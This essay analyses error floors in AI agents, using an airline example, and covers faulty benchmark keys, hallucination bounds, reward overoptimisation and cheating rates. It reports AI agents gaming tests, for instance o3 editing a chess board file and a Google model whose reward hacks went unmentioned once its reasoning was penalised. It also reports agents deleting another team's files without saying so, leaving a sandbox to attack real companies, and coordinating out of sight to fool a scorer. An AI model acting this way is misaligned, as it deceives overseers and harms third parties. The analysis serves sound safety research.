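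## Noise and missing information in the data

AI systems often lack the facts they need, as NHTSA did with the later school-bus passes. Researchers call the resulting errors "irreducible", but they use the word for three different problems, most of which have a remedy.

Some outcomes are random. Suppose a passenger asks an airline's AI agent for a yes-or-no answer on whether tomorrow's flight will leave on time. If 15% of such flights leave late and the agent knows nothing else about this one, it will be wrong at least 15% of the time. A weather forecast would lower that figure, so what counts as random depends on the information the agent has. But some uncertainty would remain however much the airline spent. The constant in the scaling laws is partly a minimum error of this kind.

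Some recorded answers are wrong or disputed. A clerk once refunded $120 when the rules required $210, and the airline's records still list $120 as correct. Checking the records against the rules would fix that error, but it wouldn't help when two experienced clerks disagree about whether to give a voucher for a two-hour delay, because there is no right answer until the airline makes a rule.

Other questions have answers that are missing from the training data. For example, a customer might ask which gate a charter flight left from in 2009, when the agent's training data doesn't mention it. A bigger model trained on the same data would do no better, but looking up the flight log would solve the problem. If the missing fact is a booking number, the agent can ask the customer for it.

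### How a faulty answer key creates a floor

Wrong labels can do less harm in training than one might expect. If clerks got one refund in ten wrong, each in a different way, the right amount would still be the most common for any given case, and a model with enough examples could learn it. But it would also learn any mistake the clerks made consistently, like forgetting the airport tax.

In a test, the mistakes don't cancel out. Let *k* be the share of wrong answers in the key and *e* the agent's true failure rate. If the agent's own mistakes never happen to match the key's, then

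measured failure rate = *k* + (1 − *k*) × *e*

With 5% of the key wrong, a hundredfold improvement looks like a threefold one.

| True failure rate | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured failure rate | 14.5% | 6.0% | 5.1% |

Anyone who plotted the second row would see an error floor at 5%, and it would have nothing to do with the agent.

τ-bench had far more than 5% of its tasks wrong. Cuadron and colleagues at Amazon had found the errors in the 24 airline tasks, out of 50, that Rabanser and colleagues left out. When Rabanser's team compared the clean tasks with the full set, accuracy was much higher on the clean ones, and measured calibration improved noticeably too. The reason is simple. Imagine an agent that reports 90% confidence on 100 tasks and gets 90 of them right. If a fifth of the keys are wrong, the test credits it with only 72 successes, and it looks badly overconfident.

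Consistency and robustness did not reliably improve on the clean tasks. This is unsurprising for consistency, because a wrong answer key makes a good agent fail every time, which counts as consistent. Faulty keys therefore can't explain why agents succeed on some attempts at a request and fail on others.

Deciding whether a task is faulty can take judgment. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026), which rechecks the airline tasks, counts a failure against the benchmark only if the agent followed the policy, reasonably did what the customer wanted, and failed because of something like an ambiguous instruction. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a case that needs no judgment, from τ²-bench, a later version of the test. A customer asked the agent to cancel two reservations and give the total cost of the others, which were $402 and $306. The agent did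 so and answered $708. It failed, as any agent giving the correct total would, because the answer key required 1628, which included reservations the customer had asked to cancel.

### Programming tests that stopped rising

Faulty problems partly explain a well-known plateau in benchmark scores. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real programming problems that experts had already screened once for faults. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the best score rose quickly at first but then only from 74.9% to 80.9% over six months, which is consistent with diminishing returns. OpenAI had engineers review 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. One set of tests called a function named "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentioned,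 so correct programs that used any other name failed.

Those faults affect about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If nobody could pass them, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, and a model at 80.9% would be solving about 97% of the sound problems. But 84% wasn't a firm limit, because GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, its written reasoning drew on release notes that revealed the name the tests required. Every leading model that OpenAI checked could reproduce some of the original problems or solutions from memory. Because faulty tests lowered scores and leaked answers raised them, nobody can work out a true failure rate from the 80.9%.

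OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. The best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, which would be impossible if models could not pass any of the broken tasks. Some tests were too lenient and accepted incomplete fixes, and this was the fault human reviewers chose most often for 9.4% of the tasks. Benchmark errors can therefore hide real failures as well as create false ones. An audit that examines only the tasks models fail, as the earlier one did, will tend to miss the lenient tests.

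In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent flagged major faults in 25.7% of the tasks, ranging from 13% in mathematics to 42% in safety tests. Removing the flagged tasks raised average scores by nearly 10% on both SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line work.

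These numbers are rough. On Terminal-Bench 2, the tool found 14 of 21 faults that the benchmark's maintainers had fixed independently, and only 58% of its findings matched their list. But the list was incomplete. The team checked 11 other findings by hand and fully confirmed 8. If the tool wrongly flagged hard tasks as faulty, removing them would also raise the average score, so the 10% may overstate the effect.

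### The same case with two answers

The benchmarks most like the airline's work test whether a system can apply written rules to a case. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) audited nine of them. In a test on tax law, the scoring program deleted decimal points before reading the answer, so $259,487.13 became 25,948,713 and counted as wrong. Fixing the scorer raised three models' scores by more than 80 percentage points with the same responses. In another tax test, the program that produced the answer key ignored an instruction to enter zero instead of a negative number. Correcting this changed 27 of 300 answers.

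A third test had the opposite fault. An agent was supposed to tell managers what their equipment would cost and whether the budget covered it. The scorer checked only for the cost, so replies that gave the wrong answer about the budget still got full marks.

One of the nine benchmarks has a provable error floor, because its test set contains 60 groups of identical cases with conflicting labels. A system that gives identical cases the same answer must disagree with at least 61 of the 11,545 labels, or about 0.5%. Xiao and Cai don't say which labels are wrong, and perhaps none are. Each case summarises a longer record, and the summary may have dropped the detail that distinguished a violation from a permitted act. It is impossible to tell from the scores whether labels are wrong, which relabelling would fix, or details are missing, which would require fuller summaries.

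### Why base models invent birthdays

Missing information does more visible harm when a model makes something up to fill the gap. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The paper explains such made-up answers as ordinary classification errors.

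Take all the plausible statements on some subject, of which *V* are valid and *E* are errors. Build a quiz in which half the items are valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in the training text, and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take this quiz, because it assigns a probability to every statement. Count its verdict as "valid" when that probability is above 1/*E*, and as "error" otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that

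share of errors in what the model writes ≥ 2 × share of quiz items it gets wrong − *V*/*E* − δ

The term *V*/*E* is small whenever there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and the total the training text gives to the same statements.

If the model accepts an error as valid, it gives that error a probability above 1/*E*, so it writes the error more often than a random pick would. If the model rejects valid statements that make up 10% of the training text, the statements it accepts make up the other 90%, and a calibrated model gives them 90% of its probability. The remaining 10% goes to statements it rejects. The valid ones among them can receive at most *V*/*E*, so nearly all of it goes to errors. The factor of 2 comes from each half of the quiz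 contributing only half the score. A calibrated model that can't tell true statements from false ones will therefore write false ones.

Birthdays are hard for a model because they follow no pattern from which it could work them out. If a person's birthday never appears in training, the model has no basis for choosing among 365 dates, and nearly every date it writes will be wrong. The error rate then depends on how often such people come up. A method due to Alan Turing estimates this frequency as the share of training examples that appear exactly once. The reasoning is that if one birthday statement is removed from the training text at random, the remaining text contains nothing about that birthday only when the statement was its sole mention. The chance of this is the share of statements that appear once.

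So if 20% of birthday facts appear once in training, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. These aren't the birthdays it saw once, which it may remember perfectly well. The single mentions only indicate how many others it never saw. The full bound, which holds with at least 99% probability, is

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln *N*) / √*N* − δ

where *s* is the share of single mentions and *N* is the number of training examples. With *s* at 20% and perfect calibration, 100 million examples give a minimum of 18%, but one million give only 8%, because the correction for chance is large in small samples. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated method with an error rate of about *s*, so nobody could prove a much higher minimum on the same assumptions.

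### What the bound assumes

The proof assumes that the facts are arbitrary, with each answer independent of the others, and that the questions come up as often as they do in the training text. It also assumes that this text contains no mistakes, which favors the model because real text contains many and base models repeat some of them.

Calibration is the most important condition. A model could avoid every error by always writing "I don't know", but people who write about a birthday usually state it, and pre-training rewards a model for matching what people write. If δ were not zero, scaling the probabilities of the accepted statements up or down would lower the loss, so training tends to push δ towards zero. GPT-4 was well calibrated as a base model and less so after reinforcement learning. The bound therefore covers base models, not the chatbots that an airline's customers use.

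In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) had proved an earlier version that left out questions and "I don't know" answers. Their example is a post about someone who ate a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. If half of such posts appear only once, a calibrated model should invent about half of those it writes. They add that in many collections the share of items that appear once stays constant as the collection grows, because new text keeps adding new facts. For facts like these, more data of the same sort might not lower a base model's error rate. Few other results in this field come as close to proving an error floor for a single resource, in this case data.

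Kalai and Vempala's theory gives no statistical reason for a model to get arithmetic wrong, since arithmetic follows rules that a model can learn. It also gives no statistical reason for a model to invent references, since titles of published articles tend to appear in many places. Models were nevertheless notorious for inventing references at the time.

A weak model can cause errors too. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", although everything it needed was in the question. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and found the only D. Kalai and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to models reading text in chunks of several letters, a problem that spelling the word out overcomes.

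### Why post-training doesn't remove the guesses

Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual scoring discourages it. Of the ten popular benchmarks they looked at, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, though possibly less than for a fair answer that included made-up information.

Two hypothetical airline agents each know the answers to 70 out of 100 customer questions. One says it doesn't know the remaining 30 and scores 70. The other guesses, gets 6 of the 30 right and scores 76. The guesser ranks higher on a leaderboard, even though it gave 24 customers false answers.

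The proposed remedy is to tell the model, in the question itself, to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, and to subtract *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A right answer earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0. A model with a probability *p* of being right can then expect

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

from answering, which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*.

| Chance of being right | 40% | 60% | 80% | 95% |
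|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty (*t* = 0) | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Penalty of 1 (*t* = 50%) | −0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Penalty of 3 (*t* = 75%) | −1.40 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Penalty of 9 (*t* = 90%) | −5.00 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

The paper gives the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2, but the formula gives 3. With a penalty of 3, the guessing agent's score drops from 76 to 4, while the other agent's score stays at 70. An airline could set the threshold from its own costs. If a right answer saves $5 of staff time and a wrong one costs $45, the penalty is 9, and the agent should pass any question to staff unless it is more than 90% sure.

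Kalai and colleagues want this rule in the main benchmarks, because a separate test for invented facts will have little effect if every prominent leaderboard rewards guessing. Stating the threshold also makes comparison fairer, since one model can then be the best at every threshold.

The paper proves that guessing raises a score but does not measure how many invented facts come from this incentive, so its claim about causes goes further than its mathematics. Companies can also train models with their own rewards, which can differ from the public scores and go wrong in other ways.

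### Systems that abstain or look things up

Kalai and colleagues reject the common view that invented facts are inevitable, and they give a simple counterexample. A system that combines a fixed list of questions and answers with a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else, never invents anything. As the bound requires, it is also badly calibrated as a model of human writing. A useful agent has to answer far more questions than this system can, so the practical difficulty is to avoid invention without refusing too much.

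Looking facts up helps with the arbitrary facts that the bound concerns. But if the search finds nothing and the scoring gives no credit for saying so, a model still scores better on average by guessing.

Some questions also leave out information that no search can supply. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobile phones. Their definition of an error excludes such cases because the answer was reasonable given the question. An agent can ask which kind of phone the user means.

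### Proofs that every model must fail

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) make a much stronger claim in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, that no architecture or amount of scaling can produce a language model free of invented facts. Their first proof lists every model and every possible question in order. It then defines the right answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the right answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's, and so on, so each model is wrong at least once.

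The proof is logically valid, but nothing ties its "right answers" to facts about the world. If question 7 asks for the chemical symbol for gold and model 7 answers "Au", the proof defines the right answer as something other than "Au". It also counts any response that differs from the defined answer as an invention, including "I don't know".

A second theorem extends this to infinitely many errors per model. The printed proof doesn't establish this, because it picks model number *k* mod (*k* + 1), which is always *k*, so it still guarantees only one error for each model on the list. A different choice would repair the proof. But even infinitely many errors among infinitely many questions could mean only one wrong answer in a trillion.

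Their third proof uses a real problem. Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Mohsin and colleagues infer that any model will be wrong about infinitely many programs, but their theorem assumes that the model must answer yes or no. An agent could instead run each program for an hour, answer "yes" if it stops, and otherwise answer "I don't know". It would never be wrong, though it would leave infinitely many cases open. Mohsin and colleagues object that refusing to answer reveals incompleteness. It does, but leaving a question open is a different failing from making up an answer, and most customers would prefer it.

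Their remaining results show that a finite model can't store an unlimited number of unconnected facts, and that the number of examples it needs grows with the number of such facts. The second limit is consistent with the birthday result. Both limits apply to what a model can answer from memory, not to facts it can look up, such as airline fares kept in a database.

### How often models make things up now

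*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of 6,000 difficult factual questions on 42 topics, run by the firm Artificial Analysis. A model's net score is its percentage of right answers minus its percentage of wrong ones, and a refusal counts as 0. In the terms used above, this is a penalty of 1, so answering raises a model's expected score whenever it is more than 50% sure. When the test began in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even the best models scored only slightly above 0.

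Scores have climbed quickly since. Artificial Analysis gave GPT-5.5 a net score of 20 in 2026 and later gave Claude Fable 5.1 a 43. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), with 67. The share of wrong answers equals the share of right answers minus the net score.

| | GPT-5.5 | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 57% | 67% | 79% |
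| Wrong | 37% | 24% | 12% |
| Partial answer or none | 6% | 9% | 9% |
| Wrong, as a share of all answers that weren't right | 86% | 73% | 57% |

The current version leaves out questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so the table probably understates the latest improvement. Most of the fall in wrong answers came from models answering more questions correctly. When Claude Fable 5.2 doesn't have the right answer, it still gives a wrong one more than half the time.

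Artificial Analysis calls the bottom row the hallucination rate, and some models have far lower rates. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B is third, at 8%, though it is tiny by current standards and presumably declines most of the questions. A model evidently doesn't need to be large to admit ignorance, so it is hard to blame invented facts on a shortage of computing power.

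Companies' own figures are lower, but they depend heavily on how the company measures. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%. Within hours, OpenAI changed that figure to 2% and the figure for the older GPT-5.6 Sol from 12.2% to 9.4%, which increased the new model's advantage from about threefold to nearly fivefold. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would reflect its best estimate.

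Invented references have almost disappeared from the newest models. Губайловский's Russian news report, *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, describes a study in which Owen Queen and a colleague at Stanford took 50 well-known quirks of language models from published papers and repeated the original prompts on 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. Nearly half of the quirks had nearly vanished from the newer models, on average about 16 months after the first paper to describe them. About 60% were still noticeable two years after publication, and three had grown stronger. The near disappearance of invented references fits Kalai and Vempala's argument that they were not statistically inevitable, though better post-training could have removed them even if the argument were wrong.

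## Training goals that miss what people want

Grading that rewards guessing is one example of a wider problem. Training works by raising a number, and nobody knows how to put a number on treating a passenger well, so the airline uses a proxy, a measurable stand-in such as the customer's rating out of five. At first, ratings and service improve together, because an agent that stops losing bookings earns better ratings. Once the agent has learned most of the honest ways to please people, the easiest way to raise ratings further may be to give refunds that the rules don't allow. More training then raises the ratings and makes the service worse. By contrast, extra training may do little for rare requests and missing facts, but it seldom does harm.

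### One bad refund, several possible faults

Suppose the agent refunds a passenger $600 and some of the airline's managers call it a mistake. Perhaps nobody told the agent that refunds over $500 need approval. In that case its instructions were incomplete, and adding the rule might prevent the next mistake. Or perhaps the agent had the rule and broke it because, in training, generous refunds earned high ratings and breaking rules wasn't penalized. In that case the reward was flawed, and repeating the rule may not help much. The managers may also disagree about the goal, as the clerks did about vouchers. If 60% favour paying in such cases and 40% oppose it, at least 40% will object whatever the agent does.

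When instructions are incomplete, a model's behavior can look like disobedience. *Is Gemini 3 scheming in the wild*, a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses apparent rule-breaking by a Google model. In one test, the instructions required the model to have a helper agent generate code to calculate a converted amount. The helper returned code but no amount. A commenter points out that this is what the instructions literally asked for, and suspects that this is why rewording other parts of them never fully eliminated the violations.

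### When a higher score means a worse answer

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when developers optimize too hard for a flawed reward. They studied reward models, which are trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its score as the true reward. This model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team used 90,000 of those comparisons to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

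The simplest way to use a proxy is best-of-*n* selection: the language model writes *n* answers, and the system keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The true reward of the chosen answers followed this formula:

R = *d*(α − β*d*)

R is the gain over the model's ordinary answers. α sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and β sets how quickly the proxy's faults eat into it. The distance *d* measures how far selection has moved the system from where it started. It is the square root of a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To calculate that, take the answers the new system gives, divide each one's probability now by its probability before, and average the natural logarithm of the result. For best-of-*n* selection this comes to

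*d*² = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.1, the true reward at distance *d* is *d* − 0.1*d*². It peaks at 2.5 when *d* is 5 and falls back to zero when *d* is 10, where the system is no better than it was before optimisation. If the proxy score equalled *d*, it would be 10 at that point, and the gap between the proxy score and the true reward would have grown with the square of the distance.

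Best-of-*n* selection would need about 200 billion answers to reach a *d* of 5, so nobody would see this proxy fail in practice. A worse proxy, with a β of 0.4, fails much sooner.

| Answers to choose from, *n* | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance, *d* | 0 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| True reward if β = 0.1 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| True reward if β = 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.8 |

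With the worse proxy, choosing from about 12 answers is best, and choosing from more than about 1,400 is worse than taking the first answer. Gao and colleagues chose their formula using data up to *n* = 1,000. It still held when they tested it at up to 60,000, which makes it much more convincing than a curve fitted after all the data were in.

Ordinary noise in the proxy can't explain the decline in true reward. Suppose the proxy were the true reward plus random noise, with both following bell curves of equal variance. If an answer scored 4 points above average, its expected true reward would be only 2 points above average, because half of its lead would be luck. Even so, a higher score would always mean a better answer on average. When the true reward falls, the proxy probably has systematic faults, such as overrating long answers, and heavy selection favors the answers that benefit from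 them.

Extra resources help if the airline spends them on its rating system. Larger reward models and more comparisons both gave better results, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. Using four times as many comparisons helped, but repeating the same ones four times didn't. Enlarging the language model from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters hardly changed the gap between proxy and true reward, or the distance at which the true reward peaked. On this evidence, the airline can't make up for a bad rating system by buying a larger model and training it on the same ratings.

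### What later work confirmed and changed

For reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself, Gao and colleagues fitted a similar formula, *d*(α − β log *d*). Some newer methods skip the reward model and train directly on people's choices between answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these methods also over-optimise, and that the same formula fits them when GPT-4's verdicts are used in place of the true reward. Adjusting for the length of answers, which was meant to correct a known fault, didn't fix the problem and may have made it worse.

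*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) brings in the amount of data. In its law, performance grows roughly in proportion to

√(the smaller of log *M* and *K*)

*M* is the number of comparisons that went into the proxy, and *K* is the KL divergence the developer allows, which is *d*² in the older notation. Performance therefore rises in proportion to *d* at first, much as in the 2022 formula. Once *K* passes log *M*, further optimisation gains nothing, and only more comparisons help, though very slowly. Doubling log *M* means squaring *M*, so an airline whose performance is limited by its 100,000 comparisons would need 10 billion to do 41% better. The law has no error floor, but its returns diminish faster than those of any power law. It describes the best that a suitable procedure can achieve, so it levels off where the older formula turns down.

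The law very closely fitted experiments with proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. But the judgments again came from a 70-billion-parameter model, so neither study covers the mistakes people make when they compare answers.

### Google's accidental penalty

A penalty, like a reward, is only a proxy for what developers want. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally penalized a model's written reasoning for reward hacking, which means passing a check without properly doing the task. According to figures from Google's safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), open discussion of reward hacking, measured by how often related words appeared, fell by 61%, while the share of reward hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

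The 61% figure counts words, and the number of shortcuts seems to have risen. Solutions showed 26% more of the features associated with hacking. If those features are a fair measure of shortcuts, for every 100 shortcuts at the start (89 discussed and 11 silent), there were 126 at the end (80 discussed and 46 silent). Anyone who monitored the run by searching the reasoning for suspicious words would have seen a large improvement.

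In a comparable run without this penalty on the reasoning, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the change. It was a small run that wasn't part of any production model, and features associated with hacking aren't proof of it. Still, Google cites the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. At the airline, the same mistake would be to dock an agent points for writing "this refund breaks the rules, but it will get me five stars", because the agent could improve its score by leaving the sentence out.

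### Cheating rates from 0.8% to 62.8%

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks for each of 20 models, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent told to free space in a shared file store deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

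| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

If some fixed limit of current technology forced agents to cheat in, say, 10% of these runs, no model could score much below 10%. The lowest score shows that any such minimum is at most about 1%, give or take the error of the test. Time doesn't explain the differences between models either, because Gray Swan dates GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Hydrogen only five days apart in November, and one cheated 23 times as often as the other. The uncertainty ranges are wide (for Claude Opus 5.5, from 1.2% to 7.8%), but not nearly wide enough to explain a 23-fold difference.

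The scores don't show what the companies with better results did. They may have used rewards that are harder to cheat, or caught more cheating during training. Some models may also recognize when they are being tested, already a worry with GPT-6.2 Astra, and this could explain part of the difference. *Why do models task game* reports that models which cheat more as agents also tend to make up more answers to impossible questions, such as those about a software tool that doesn't exist. The link might reflect a general readiness to bluff, or only differences in companies' priorities.

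An average cheating rate of 0.8% may also hide a persistent failure. A model that cheated 20% of the time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would have the same average.

Cheating does not consistently rise or fall as models become more capable. Ward (2026), in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law*, describes an experiment in which Palisade Research told models to win at chess against a program they could not beat by normal play. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to hack the game in 36% of its runs. The later o3 did so in 88%, for instance by editing the file that stored the board, and never won a normal game. By contrast, the cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests fell from 14.1% for Claude Opus 5 to 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5.

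### How much clearer instructions achieve

The instruction "win" doesn't rule out editing the board, so the natural response to results like o3's is that people should write better instructions. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested whether that helps, using 22 models and 23 cybersecurity tasks. Each model tried each task under three sets of instructions, and the study checked all 1,518 runs individually.

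With the ordinary instructions, all but one of the models cheated, mostly by finding published solutions or reading the answer from the test's files. On average, they passed 41.5% of the tasks, but only 26.1% without cheating. This kind of failure raises benchmark scores, so it is easy to mistake for progress. Under the strictest instructions, which listed the forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%.

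That is a large gain from a few sentences. But eight models still cheated, and four cheated more than before. Cheating also shifted from searching the web towards probing the computers that ran the test. If a rule against one shortcut only leads models to another, the list of rules will keep growing, but changing the reward might deal with several shortcuts at once.

AI models sometimes cheat even when the rules are clear. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, counts it as cheating when a model leaves the permitted scope of a test or takes an explicitly forbidden action. It treats its cheating rates as minimums because its automatic monitor may miss cases. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes voiced concern about a forbidden action and then took it anyway, while Claude Mythos Preview recognised the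 rules and made exceptions for itself. Explaining the rules again would presumably do little to change either model's behaviour. Training that rewarded results and seldom penalised rule-breaking seems a more likely cause than unclear rules.

The setting matters at least as much as the wording. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six leading models. When agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. Of those who then saw a teammate cheat successfully, 94% cheated. Agents who had seen a teammate do this were also more likely to cheat on a new problem with an empty record (70%, against 32% of agents who hadn't). A rate like Gray Swan's 0.8% therefore applies to a model in a particular setting, and an airline that lets its agents read each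 other's work could get a very different rate.

### Whether any set of rules can be complete

Critics of the whole approach hold that no finite specification (what a system is meant to do, including its instructions and its training reward) covers every case. An incident in July partly supports this view. A group of OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of the closed system where they were supposed to work and attacked another company, Hugging Face. Probably nobody had thought to write a rule about message boards, and according to Faisal, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved one while looking for ways to fool the automatic scorer.

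A finite set of instructions can still cover cases its writer never foresaw. The single rule "Never refund more than the passenger paid" applies to every fare the airline will ever sell. "Ask before doing anything irreversible that no rule mentions" would have covered the deleted files and many similar surprises. But such a rule works only if the agent notices when it applies and has no reason to ignore it. The agent that deleted the files would have had to consider whether anyone else was using them. People also work from incomplete instructions, and employers who get good results usually have staff who know when to ask. Training can make agents better at this, but an agent that asks about 300 of its 1,000 daily requests hands much of the work back to people.

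The argument from incompleteness, like Arbuzov and colleagues' argument about new types of failure, doesn't show how often the gaps matter. Better rewards and instructions have the stronger record on faults that somebody has already found. Cheating fell by three quarters in Kouremetis's study, and Gray Swan's best models rarely cheat.

However, test scenarios contain only the gaps their designers thought of, so a score of 0.8% does not show how often models would exploit other gaps. AISI also warns, according to The Decoder, that the harm could grow even if models cheat no more often, because a more capable model can find shortcuts that do more damage and are harder to detect. If the airline's agent broke rules a tenth as often but could now cancel a whole day's flights instead of issuing one bad refund, the airline might well be worse off.

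## How far human feedback and review go

The airline can have people read the agent's real conversations to look for gaps its tests missed. This can prevent a future mistake only if a reviewer reads the faulty conversation and notices the fault. Someone then has to turn the reviewer's judgment into training, perhaps by writing a better answer for the agent to copy, or by picking the better of two answers so that a reward model can learn the preference. Even then, the training helps only if it changes how the agent treats other passengers.

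Returns shrink at the first step, for a reason unrelated to AI. Suppose a reviewer takes three minutes to read a conversation and notices 80% of failures.

| Failures per 1,000 requests | 100 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of reading per failure found | 0.6 | 6 | 63 | 625 |

Each extra nine of reliability, such as a rise from 99% to 99.9%, means that a reviewer must read ten times as many conversations, on average, to find a failure. An airline with a fixed reviewing budget will therefore give its developers fewer examples of failures to learn from as the agent improves.

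Reviewers' time is also costly, especially if they have to be experts. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) call human annotation slow and expensive, which they say makes it attractive to have language models judge and label the work instead.

### Noisy judgments and hard ones

Suppose each reviewer picks the better of two nearly equal answers 70% of the time. If reviewers make their mistakes independently, a majority of three will be right 78% of the time, a majority of nine 90%, and a majority of fifteen 95%. The first two extra votes add eight points, and the last six add only five. The airline may not need those votes, though, because random mistakes in training data largely cancel out, as with the clerks' scattered refund errors. The agent may well learn more from one verdict on each of fifteen conversations than from fifteen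 verdicts on one.

Hard cases are worse because reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. A reviewer with three minutes to check a refund on a six-flight ticket will probably approve any total that looks right. Training then rewards answers that look right, which is how over-optimisation of a flawed reward begins. More reviewers of the same skill would approve the same totals, so the airline needs a fares specialist or a program that calculates the refund.

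However, a supervisor's ability does not strictly limit what a model can learn. In weak-to-strong training, a smaller model labels the examples and a larger one trains on those labels, mistakes included. The larger model can end up more accurate than its supervisor because it also draws on what it already knew. Goel and colleagues ran 180 of these trainings, with 12 pairs of models and 15 datasets, and found that the larger model gained most on tasks where the two models differed most. Similarly, a clerk who knows fares but not baggage rules could teach more to an agent that knows baggage rules but not fares than to one that knows exactly what the clerk knows.

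### One failure in 10,000

Some failures are so rare that most samples don't contain one. If the agent cancels the wrong booking once in 10,000 conversations, the chance that 1,000 randomly chosen conversations include such a case is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 9.5%

| Conversations reviewed | 1,000 | 10,000 | 30,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of including the failure | 9.5% | 63% | 95% | 99.995% |

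Reading 30,000 conversations would take one person 1,500 hours, most of a working year. In that year the agent, handling 1,000 requests a day, would cancel the wrong booking about 36 times. A reviewer who wrongly flags one good conversation in 100 would add to the work by raising about 300 false alarms in that sample, compared with three real failures.

Reading conversations at random is a poor way to find rare failures when reviewers know roughly where to look. The airline could have staff read every conversation that ended in a cancellation and ignore the rest. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how well such a search can work and how it can fail. Anthropic had tested Claude models on cybersecurity tasks and told them they were in a simulation with no internet access. A misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet, and they broke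 into real companies' systems. A search of roughly 141,000 transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access found three such incidents.

A fourth incident, from January 2026, was in a set of transcripts that the search had left out. Anthropic came across that set in August while gathering material to share with METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

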